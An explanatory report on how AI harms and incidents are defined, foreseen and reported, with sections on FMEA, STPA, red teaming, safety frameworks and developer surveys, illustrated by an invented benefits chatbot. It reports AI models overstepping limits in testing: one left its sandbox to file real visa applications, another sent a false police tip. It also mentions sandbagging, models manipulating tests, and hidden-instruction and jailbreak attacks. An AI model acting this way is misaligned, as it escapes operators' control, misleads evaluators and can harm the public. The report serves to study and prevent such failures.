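# How AI developers investigate harm from design to deployment, and how incidents in live systems are reported

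## What counts as an AI harm, an incident and a lifecycle?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, screen job applications, drive cars and carry out long tasks on the internet with little supervision, and some of them hurt people. Developers try to foresee harm and test for it before release. After release, they monitor for harm, take complaints and investigate what went wrong. Governments have begun to require reports of the most serious cases, and independent groups keep public records of cases that reach the news. These organisations do not all define their terms the same way, so one may count an event as an incident while another that knows about the event does not.

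The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, uses the term more broadly. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes the interfaces, databases, human operators and office routines around a model, because a harmful event often depends on those as well.

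In an invented example, a city benefits office hires a software firm to build a chatbot that will shorten its telephone queues. The firm builds it on a large language model rented from an AI laboratory. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Claimants describe their circumstances, and the chatbot tells them whether they qualify. It applies an out-of-date income limit to people with part-time earnings and wrongly tells some of them that they are ineligible.

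The laboratory is the model's developer, or "provider" in European Union law. The firm is a downstream developer, meaning it builds a product on someone else's model. The office is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and the claimants are the system's users. A claimant's children are affected bystanders because they go without when the money does not arrive, even though they never used the chatbot.

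### From hazard to harm

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines AI harm as a setback to the interests of a person or group that results from the design, deployment or use of an AI system. Damage to the environment also counts. Setbacks to interests include lost money, a ruined reputation or an unfair refusal, as well as bodily injury. Harm does not require anyone to be at fault, and not every error causes harm, since a wrong answer that nobody reads does not set back anyone's interests.

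In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) divide the development of harm into four steps drawn from safety science. A hazard is a condition or capability in a system that enables it to cause harm, such as the old income limit in the chatbot's reference documents. It becomes a "situation" when it enters an environment where it could cause harm, which happens when the office puts the chatbot on its website. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of a circumstance outside the system's control. A harm event is one in which someone is harmed.

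Wei and Heim call the first two steps issues and the last two incidents, for a practical reason. People can find an issue only by looking for it, for instance through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But an incident can come to light through its effects, so people who know nothing about how the system works inside may notice it first.

### Four ways to define an incident

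In its narrowest sense an AI incident is an event in which an AI system did harm. The OECD's definition is close to this. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, count any event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of certain kinds:

- injury or harm to health, including mental health
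- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss counted under property

The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" when such harm could plausibly follow but has not, and it includes near misses. "Hazard" therefore has two meanings in this field. Wei and Heim use it for a flaw in a system, while the OECD also uses it for an event that almost caused harm.

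Perset and Aranda reserve "serious AI incident" for death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, and serious harm to property, communities or the environment. They aligned that wording with the draft EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in which "serious incident" is the legal term for an incident grave enough to report to the authorities. Small events can together amount to a serious incident. If a few hundred claimants each lose a modest sum, for example, their combined losses might qualify even though no single loss would. US state laws use "critical safety incident" for the events that large developers must report, and the thresholds vary from law to law.

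Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The database's editors record public allegations but do not rule on them. To decide whether a system is implicated, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause.

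In the guide, an event counts as near harm only if something independent of the system interrupted the chain of events leading to harm. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power is near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A chatbot's wrong answer that no one relies on is usually an "issue" or a product error.

Wei and Heim themselves define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have caused it, which includes near misses. One estimate they cite from health care puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events, so two accurate registers of the same hospital or chatbot could differ by two orders of magnitude if only one counts near misses.

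In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, systems that carry out actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. It counts whether or not it affects anyone outside. Actions that an attacker induced, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads, are not considered uninstructed. A control near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

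One case shows how far this differs from a test of harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. It is hard to identify anyone who was harmed, but the model had left its practice environment for a live government process, and Hoefer considers this much the kind of event the agencies have in mind.

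In the agencies' full term, "SI control incident", "SI" stands for "super intelligence". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) reports that President Trump issued an order on 29 September 2026 that tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that the order defines the new term by the old statutory definition of AI. In a federal document, "SI" therefore covers both the benefits chatbot and the most advanced model, whereas in the technology industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. In early December 2026, some federal web pages still mixed the two terms, and California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

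The chatbot can fail in several ways, and the four definitions sort the failures differently. A few of the entries are judgement calls.

| What happens | OECD | AI Incident Database | Wei and Heim's effects-based definition | US control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, a tester notices the old income limit | Hazard | Issue at most | Hazard, so an issue | No |
| The chatbot goes live with the flaw | Hazard | Issue | Situation, so an issue | No |
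| A claimant gets the wrong answer, disbelieves it and applies anyway | Hazard | Usually an issue or product error | Near miss, so an incident | No |
| A claimant is about to withdraw a claim when a caseworker steps in | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Near miss, so an incident | No |
| A claimant gives up and loses three months of payments | Incident | Incident | Harm event, so an incident | No |
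| The chatbot, now able to edit files but told only to answer questions, closes claims; staff restore them before any payment stops | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Near miss, so an incident | Yes |
| An outsider tricks the chatbot into closing claims, and payments stop | Incident | Incident | Harm event, through a breach of security | No, because an attacker directed it |

The federal definition does not cover the failure that harms claimants most in this example, a confident wrong answer. The chatbot was doing its assigned job badly, and a program that only answers questions is hardly an agent. This exclusion is not a flaw, because the definition is meant to track whether operators still control their agents. But a company could truthfully report no control incidents in a year when its product hurt thousands of people.

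### The lifecycle, and who can see what

The lifecycle of an AI system includes design, data, training, testing, release, use, updating and withdrawal. Perset and Aranda point out that hazards may be present at any stage, and that harm can occur before wide release, for example when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. Wei and Heim add that a model could harm a company's own employee during training or testing.

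At the design stage, hardly anyone outside the project can see the work. The office decides that the chatbot will answer questions about eligibility, and the firm chooses which documents the chatbot will draw on. A claimants' group might point out that part-time earnings change from month to month, but only if somebody asks. An impact assessment is one occasion to ask. It is a structured written review of whom a system could hurt, how, and what its makers will do about it.

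During training, only the laboratory knows what goes into its model. The firm knows its own documents and settings, and learns about the model mainly from its answers and from what the laboratory publishes. Testing tends to be divided in the same way. The laboratory can check the model for dangerous abilities, but has little reason to test it on one city's income limits. The firm could run that test but may not think of it. The office, which knows the benefit rules best, may see only a demonstration.

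Once the chatbot is in use, the people with the best evidence of harm have the least technical knowledge. The firm may hold logs of the conversations, but in a log, a polite, fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one. The office can notice complaints, or a fall in applications from part-time workers. Each claimant sees a single answer and cannot compare it with what others received. The children see only that money is short, and may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Wei and Heim distinguish detecting that an incident has happened from tracing it to an AI system.

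People also tend to report harm to the organisation they dealt with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers who had reported problems with products told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If claimants behave likewise, the benefits office will receive most of the complaints and the laboratory very few, unless the office and the firm pass them on. Post-deployment monitoring, watching a released system and its effects for signs of harm, therefore needs more than one organisation to work well.

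Earlier test results may no longer hold after an update. If the laboratory replaces its model, the chatbot may answer differently even though the firm has changed nothing, and the firm will find out only by testing again. Withdrawing the chatbot stops the wrong answers but does not restore any payments. If the firm deletes the logs at the same time, it may destroy the material needed for a root-cause analysis, an inquiry that traces an incident to the technical and organisational conditions that produced it.

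### Four dates

Every incident has a date when it happened. It may also have dates when somebody detected it, when somebody told the people affected or the authorities, and when it became public. Delays and legal deadlines are measured between these dates, so it is hard to judge a complaint that a company was "slow" without knowing which two dates are meant.

Hoefer gives an example in which all four dates are at least roughly known. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, told the department in early October and disclosed it publicly that month. The police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Only better monitoring could have shortened that part, because a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would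 not yet have applied.

The date of detection also depends on who detects the problem. Suppose the benefits chatbot gives its first wrong answer on 3 March and the first claimant misses a payment on 1 April. A legal-aid adviser notices the pattern on 12 May and writes to the office, where someone opens the letter on 10 June. The office warns claimants on 1 July, and a newspaper runs the story on 15 September. Counting from the day it opened the letter, the office acted within three weeks. But the first claimant waited almost four months for a correction, and the adviser had known about the problem for the last seven weeks of that time.

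Public records may preserve only one of these dates. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the event or, in a continuing episode, the date of the first harm. If editors cannot establish an earlier date, they are to use that of a lawsuit, an investigation or the first public report. If the newspaper did not report when the payments stopped, the chatbot's entry might be dated 15 September, and a researcher who assumed the problem began then would place its start five and a half months too late.

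## How do developers look for harms before release?

If someone had spotted the old income limit before the benefits chatbot went live, no claimant would have lost money because of it. Developers can do some of the work of finding such faults on paper, before there is anything to test. Other methods need a working system that testers can attack or measure.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) combines many of these methods in an internal audit, which a company's own staff carry out during development. The auditors first review what the product is for and whom it might affect. They then find out who is building each part, start a list of possible failures and collect the project's documents. Next they test the system, giving priority to the failures that matter most. Finally, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree with the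 engineers on a plan to reduce the risks, which may mean dropping the product. The paper applies the audit to two invented cases, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens for child abuse. Raji and colleagues thought that more varied faces in the training data might be enough to fix the booth, but that the company might have to cancel the screening tool.

Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that a company would not show to outsiders. But they share the company's interest in a good result, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard for them to be independent.

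### Impact assessments and lists of harms

An impact assessment can come first because it needs only a description of the product. In Raji and colleagues' version, the team writes down how the system might change people's health, rights, property and communities, and judges how severe each effect would be where the system will be used. If the benefits chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, a claimant wastes a bus fare, but if it is wrong about eligibility, a family may go without food money. A team that looked only at the chatbot's overall error rate would miss that difference.

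The team would list claimants, their children, caseworkers and telephone staff, and write what could go wrong for each group and how the office will respond. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part, since developers have trouble seeing their own assumptions. They also advise against yes/no questions, which people can answer without thinking. "How will you learn that an income limit has changed?" requires more thought than "Are the income limits up to date?"

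People who have never thought about harm may not know where to start, and a taxonomy, or classified list, of harms can prompt them. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five types. For the chatbot, each type suggests a different question:

- Representational harm, such as stereotyping: does the chatbot treat single parents as likely cheats?
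- Allocative harm, the loss of money or opportunities: who could miss a payment?
- Quality-of-service harm, when a system works worse for some groups: does it understand people who write in broken English?
- Interpersonal harm, which people do to each other with the system's help: could a violent former partner use it to find a claimant's address?
- Societal harm: could eligible people stop applying for benefits altogether?

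Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, used a taxonomy in a similar way. They showed it to 15 artists who worked with text-to-image models, which turn written descriptions into pictures, and discussed what harms the artists saw in those models.

A list can also narrow people's thinking. Shelby and colleagues warn that any taxonomy draws attention to some issues and away from others, and that lists of technical failures often do little to help identify who will get hurt. De Miguel Velázquez (2025) surveyed and interviewed practitioners about how they imagine harm, and argues in *Beyond Templates* that checklists and impact assessments often assume everyone means the same thing by it. An engineer who thinks of harm as offensive language could fill in the whole form for the benefits chatbot without considering a missed payment. New templates continue to appear, such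 as a *Corporate AI Risk Assessment Framework* from May 2026 in the Partnership on AI's *Resource Library*, but a better form won't solve this problem unless the people filling it in discuss what they mean by harm.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s to work out how each part of a product or process could fail. Rismani and colleagues set out the steps of FMEA and applied it to a text-to-image product.

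The team first lists what the system has to do. The benefits chatbot reads a message, looks up the relevant rule, applies it to the claimant's circumstances and replies. The team then lists the failure modes of each step, meaning the ways it could go wrong. In the look-up step, for example, the chatbot could retrieve an income limit that is no longer in force.

Each failure mode gets three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) measures how bad the effect would be, and occurrence (O) how likely the failure is. The detection score (D) measures how hard the failure is to catch, so 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss it. The team multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

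RPN = S × O × D

Suppose the team gives the old income limit a severity of 8, because a family could lose months of income. It scores occurrence at 4, because limits rarely change, and detection difficulty at 6, because the office relies on complaints. The priority number is 8 × 4 × 6 = 192.

The team then proposes that caseworkers check a sample of the chatbot's answers against the current rules every week. With this check, detection difficulty falls to 2 and the priority number falls to 8 × 4 × 2 = 64.

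That is a fall of two thirds, but the chatbot gives as many wrong answers as before. The office will only find out sooner, and how much sooner depends on how many answers it checks. If the chatbot gives 4,000 answers a week and one in 200 uses the old limit, 20 answers a week are wrong. Caseworkers who check 50 answers a week will find a wrong one about every four weeks, by which time about 80 claimants may have had bad advice. Given that delay, a detection score of 2 looks optimistic.

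Multiplying the scores causes another problem, which shows up when the team compares different failures.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection difficulty | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old income limit, office relies on complaints | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |
| Old income limit, caseworkers check a sample | 8 | 4 | 2 | 64 |
| Wrong appeal deadline, claimant loses the right to appeal | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
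| Wrong form, claimant has to apply again | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

Losing the right to appeal is far worse than filling in a second form, but both failures have a priority number of 64. The scores are only ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying them treats it as if it were. If the team had labelled the worse outcome 9 instead of 8, the order of the scale would be the same, but the priority number would be 72 and the tie would disappear. Ten different combinations of scores give 64, with severities from 1 to 8. A sensible team looks at severity first and uses the priority number only to order failures of similar severity.

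The more recent *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) presents an "AI-FMEA", an adaptation of FMEA that covers failures in data, models and software tools, and in the organisation around them. It describes how changes in the documents a system draws on can pass straight into its answers, roughly as happens with the benefits chatbot. The method also covers unclear rules about whom to alert, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Both can stop staff from noticing or containing a technical fault.

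Language models can now draft the tables. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), they can suggest failure modes, causes and effects, but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people have to check the results. Small inconsistencies matter because the three scores are multiplied together. Adding one point to each score for the old income limit would raise its priority number from 192 to 315.

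### The same chatbot as a control loop

A system can do harm even when every part works as intended. Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for such cases. They study how the people and machines in a system direct one another, and what information each receives in return. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and Rismani and colleagues both describe STPA in four steps.

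Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss when conditions are bad. For the chatbot, the loss is that an eligible claimant goes without income, and the hazard is that an eligible person believes they cannot claim. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) shows how to restate a hazard as a constraint, a rule that the system must never enter that state. The chatbot's constraint is that no eligible person may come away from it believing they cannot claim.

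The second step is to map who controls what and what feedback they get. The chatbot influences claimants by telling them whether they qualify, and their messages are its feedback. The caseworker decides each claim, with the application as feedback. The caseworker also has to correct the chatbot by reporting wrong answers to the firm, and learns of those answers mostly from claimants who apply or complain.

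In the third step, the analysts ask when each action would be unsafe to take, leave out or take at the wrong time.

| Who acts | Action | When it becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Tells a claimant that they do not qualify | The limit is out of date, or the claimant's earnings vary |
| Chatbot | Refers a claimant to a caseworker | It makes no referral in a doubtful case |
| Caseworker | Corrects a wrong answer | The correction comes after the claimant has given up |
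| Benefits office | Sends the firm a new income limit | The firm gets it after the rule has changed |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about and lead to a loss. Suppose the chatbot wrongly turns away a part-time worker, who believes it and does not apply. The caseworker receives no application or complaint, and so has no reason to correct the chatbot. As more claimants believe the wrong answer, the office receives fewer calls and claims, which looks like success because it bought the chatbot to shorten its telephone queues.

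The FMEA recorded that this failure was hard to detect, but only as a single score. STPA shows why it is hard to detect and leads to a different remedy. The chatbot could pass every negative answer to a caseworker, or the office could phone some of the people the chatbot turned away.

STPA also finds a harm that involves no failure. A claimant works extra shifts in March and asks the chatbot about benefits. The chatbot applies the current income limit and correctly says that the claimant earns too much. In April the shifts end and the claimant becomes eligible, but does not ask again and so misses out on benefits. The caseworker dealt properly with every application that arrived. An FMEA of the chatbot's steps would not list this harm, because no step went wrong.

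Rismani and colleagues got a similar result on a more realistic case. They interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated text-to-image models, then applied FMEA and STPA to three stages of such a product, from preparing the training data to its use by a film-maker. At the data stage, they identified 22 failure modes with FMEA and 22 unsafe actions with STPA. They found with both methods that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. They found only with STPA that the team responsible for ethical standards might deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use.

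The researchers carried out this proof of concept without the product's developers, and nobody knows which of the predicted problems would have happened. They stress that the results depend on where analysts draw the boundaries of the system. If the benefits team had included "the office sends the firm new limits" as a step in its FMEA, it could have found the late update that way too. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) treats the two methods as complementary, which seems right. FMEA helps a team decide what to fix first. STPA doesn't estimate likelihood, so it can produce a long list in no particular order, but a team using it is less likely to overlook what happens between departments.

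Each analysis took the lead researcher only 10 to 12 hours, so expertise may be a bigger obstacle than time. STPA needs someone who understands the whole arrangement, and in the chatbot's case that knowledge is split between the firm and the office. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) turned STPA into a guideline for AI teams, called PHASE, and reports a trial with graduate students. Work from 2025 and 2026 has applied STPA to the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems. One constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. To meet it, a developer has to measure those capabilities.

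### Red teaming

Red teaming tests whether a suspected failure happens. A developer chooses the harms to look for, ideally from an earlier analysis, and pays employees or outsiders to try to cause them. The testers vary their approach, record what works and pass it on to engineers. After engineers fix a problem, the testers repeat the old attacks, because a change that blocks one can make another work again.

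One tester of the benefits chatbot might pose as a claimant with two jobs and irregular pay, and ask the same question in ten ways. Another might upload a letter with a hidden instruction to reveal other people's records.

The largest laboratories do this on a bigger scale and have automated part of it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI used internal and external testers as well as automated attackers. It also repeated jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, from earlier rounds of testing. According to a separate OpenAI safety overview, some of its other tests came from difficult requests people had made to its live products, which are useful because real users think of things that testers do not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the goal that its own red team should become better at finding jailbreaks than the combined participants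 in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws.

Red teaming can prove that a system has a flaw, but it provides little evidence that a system has none. Red teams also tend to look for what a hostile person might do, so they can miss harms that involve no attacker, such as the old income limit. A tester would have to know the current limit to recognise the answer as wrong. Some researchers have therefore brought ordinary users into red teaming, because they know how a system fits into people's lives. Xiao and colleagues note that critics question whether this makes companies more accountable or mainly helps them manage their own risks.

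### Tests that decide a release

An evaluation is a test that developers can run on different versions of a system under the same conditions. The firm could write 500 questions about benefits, many of them about cases close to an income limit, and refuse to release any version that gets more than a few wrong. It has to set the pass mark in advance, or it will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets.

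The largest laboratories have published safety frameworks that apply this idea to catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, the company describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, and tests whether a model has reached them. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and the company must halt further development until it has specified them. A group of senior staff makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who make the decisions and are overseen by a board committee.

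"Severe harm" here means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The benefits chatbot could wrongly turn away every claimant in the city and the harm would still fall far below that level. OpenAI says it handles lesser harms in other ways, so a model that is acceptable under its severe-harm thresholds may still be unsafe for many ordinary uses.

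In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Partly for that reason, and partly because of a separate security incident, it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released the model that month. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that at launch, OpenAI limited Astra's cybersecurity work to defensive tasks such as code review and blocked it from writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws.

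The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. But OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough, and in the August announcement it said it would revise the framework.

Anthropic has changed what its thresholds commit it to. It originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, careless ones will determine the pace of development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.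 Under the July 2026 version, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with competitors' risks, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

All these decisions depend on how well the tests measure a model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) records in its history of the policy that in 2024 it found some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Leaving these out can make a model look weaker than it is, although Anthropic thought the effect was probably small. In February 2026 it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would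 like.

A model may also behave differently during a test. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for responses to safety tests that differ significantly from performance under real conditions. Under its framework, OpenAI can respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes this or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot guarantee the safety of models that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

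### What no test before release can find

Some harms are too rare to show up in a test of practical size. If the firm runs 500 test conversations and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 200,000 conversations a year would produce about 1,200 failures. Other effects appear only when many people use the system. A few testers who get wrong answers can't cause a fall in applications across the city, or lead the office to cut telephone staff because calls have dropped.

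Long use changes people's behaviour too. Caseworkers may check the chatbot's answers closely in the first month and barely glance at them after a year. Claimants may stop calling the office, then forget that they can. Even a well-designed two-week trial would miss both changes.

The setting can also change after release. A recession could bring the chatbot thousands of claimants with unfamiliar work histories, or advisers in a neighbouring city with different rules could start to use it. Raji and colleagues cite research on criminal justice and web journalism that found large gaps between how designers pictured a system and how people used it. De Miguel Velázquez argues that most real-world AI harms arise from the interaction between people and systems, while safety evaluations still concentrate on the model.

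Developers can narrow this gap by making tests more realistic. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI ran Astra through a simulated deployment of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and recorded about half as many alerts about serious unwanted behaviour as with the previous model. But internal coding tasks would not show much about how a worried parent uses a benefits chatbot.

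A team can foresee some of these effects but not measure them before release. The benefits team could predict from its STPA that claimants would go quiet when the chatbot turned them away, but it could count them only from the office's records after release. Rismani and colleagues recommend updating both kinds of analysis after major changes, unexpected failures and near misses. The scores in an FMEA are predictions that real use can prove wrong. If the old income limit goes unnoticed for two months despite the weekly checks, a detection score of 2 was too low, and the team should recheck its other scores.

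## Do development teams examine harms at every stage?

Many AI products come from teams that, like the firm in the benefits example, build on a model someone else trained. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied such teams in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each, surveyed 86, and sorted the 874 incidents then in the AI Incident Database by type of failure. They conclude that developers are well aware of safety problems but often do too little about them, especially when preparing a project and choosing a pre-trained model.

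### Developers who build on someone else's model

The survey respondents rated eight safety concerns from 1 to 5, and each averaged at least 4.21. Of the respondents, 97% thought it very or extremely important to check the content of fine-tuning data, the extra examples a team uses to adapt a model to its own task.

The next table shows what developers do about such concerns. In the survey, a score of 1 meant "I don't do this at all" and 4 meant the developer treats the practice as a critical task.

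| Stage | Practice | Interviewees who mentioned it (of 18) | Average survey score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and choice of model | Find out what the datasets contain | 3 | Not asked |
| | Read about the model's properties and risks | 5 | Not asked |
| | Work out who will use the product and what is sensitive for them | 3 | Not asked |
| Development | Improve the quality of the data | 9 | 3.25 |
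| | Follow security practices | 9 | 3.24 |
| | Refine the model or system repeatedly | 11 | 3.04 |
| | Filter what goes in and comes out | 7 | Not asked |
| Testing | Build a set of safety tests | 10 | 3.01 |
| | Test the model's safety | 14 | 3.07 |
| After release | Monitor what goes in and comes out | 7 | Not asked |
| | Collect users' feedback on safety | 9 | 2.86 |
| Throughout | Keep clear documentation | 10 | 2.93 |
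| | Work with other teams and experts | 9 | 3.09 |

To keep the survey short, the researchers included only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. They therefore didn't ask the 86 respondents about preparation, and the evidence that this stage is weak comes only from the 18 interviews. Those interviews give the finding some support, because the interviewers went through development stage by stage and asked what people worried about when selecting a model. But an interviewee who always reads a model's documentation may not have thought to mention it.

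Eight interviewees said they relied on the companies that supply models to follow safe practices. That is reasonable for some risks, since a small firm can't inspect a large laboratory's training data. But relying on suppliers would not help with a local fault such as the benefits chatbot's old income limit.

Testing was the most common practice in the interviews, but how much developers did varied widely. Some put a few random questions to the model and read the answers. Others combined automated scores with human review of data from live use. One developer complained that "there is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". Survey respondents tested more often for bad model behaviour (3.22) than for data problems (2.95) or misuse (2.94).

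Collecting users' feedback on safety had the lowest score, and 11 respondents (12.8%) never did it. But the highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.39 points on a four-point scale, so the survey alone doesn't show that any of these practices is rare.

Gao and colleagues then compared developers' concerns with the incidents. Half of the incidents (50.3%) involved an unreliable model, which developers already worried about. Unintended use or over-reliance, such as firing employees on a program's recommendation without human review, occurred in 30.9%, and some incidents involved both problems. Developers had rated unintended use or over-reliance lowest of the eight concerns.

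This suggests that developers underestimate what happens when people trust a product too much or use it for a purpose it wasn't designed for. It does not show that their tests fail, because the interviewees may not have built any of the systems in the database, and products whose testing prevented harm never get an entry. Problems with training data are also hard to see from outside, which may be why pre-training data accounted for only four incidents.

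The respondents agreed most strongly about two obstacles, a shortage of people and poor documentation of models and datasets, which both scored 4.26 out of 5. How teams protected data also depended on company rules. One interviewee's employer required staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while a small team relied on a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office.

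The samples may make practice look better than it is. Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people. They recruited 13 by writing to 667 users of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found the other five through their own contacts. People who give up an hour to discuss AI safety probably care about it more than most. After contacting individual subscribers, the researchers approached organisations, starting with the largest, and seven of the interviewees worked for large organisations. The survey respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and almost half had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. The researchers screened out implausible accounts of past projects but could not verify the rest.

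### 107 impact assessments at one company

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) studies an unnamed company that runs an audio-streaming platform in more than 180 countries. In 2021 the company introduced central requirements for teams that build algorithms, including a written assessment with more than two dozen questions. A trained representative helped each team. Ashar and colleagues analysed 107 assessments of systems for recommendations, personalisation and subscriptions, along with eight interviews with engineers, product leaders and the staff who supported the process.

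The teams found harms specific to their products. One system made compilations of an artist's work only if the artist had released a minimum number of tracks, so newer artists missed out on the exposure. Recommendations could be worse in countries where the company had little data, and a fraud detector might cut off genuine subscribers. According to the researchers, the assessments improved search and recommendations and led some teams to use less personal data.

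The teams met three groups of obstacles:

- Technical problems and methods: teams did not know how to measure fairness or what score should prompt action. Some systems had to assemble their results within a tenth of a second, which limited the analysis that teams could run.
- Infrastructure and operations: after reorganisations, teams inherited old systems that nobody fully understood. Some lacked the data they needed for tests, and others depended on a system owned by another team, whose priorities they could not change.
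- Resources and priorities: teams lacked time and engineers to run the tests that the central guidance called for, and product work competed with problems they had identified themselves.

One question in the assessment asked whether a team had measured unequal outcomes for listeners or creators and, if not, which tests were necessary and when the team planned to run them. A team could therefore complete the assessment honestly without ever running the tests. The 107 assessments show that people thought about harm in many important systems, but not how many systems they tested.

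Ashar and colleagues report themes rather than counts, so readers cannot tell whether five teams or 80 lacked time. Product teams had chosen the systems as high priorities, which probably left out some neglected ones. The assessments did not directly involve listeners or artists who might have been harmed. Still, the company was large and had a central policy, training and dedicated staff. If its teams struggled to follow up their own findings, a small firm without any of these is likely to struggle more.

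Teams asked for worked examples, automatic alerts and support earlier in a product's life. Some wanted a specialist to join them, while others wanted a central group to take over part of the analysis. Participants in several interviews noted that teams might become less committed the further central guidance was from their practical needs. A longer form alone would probably not have helped.

### Do practitioners agree on what harm is?

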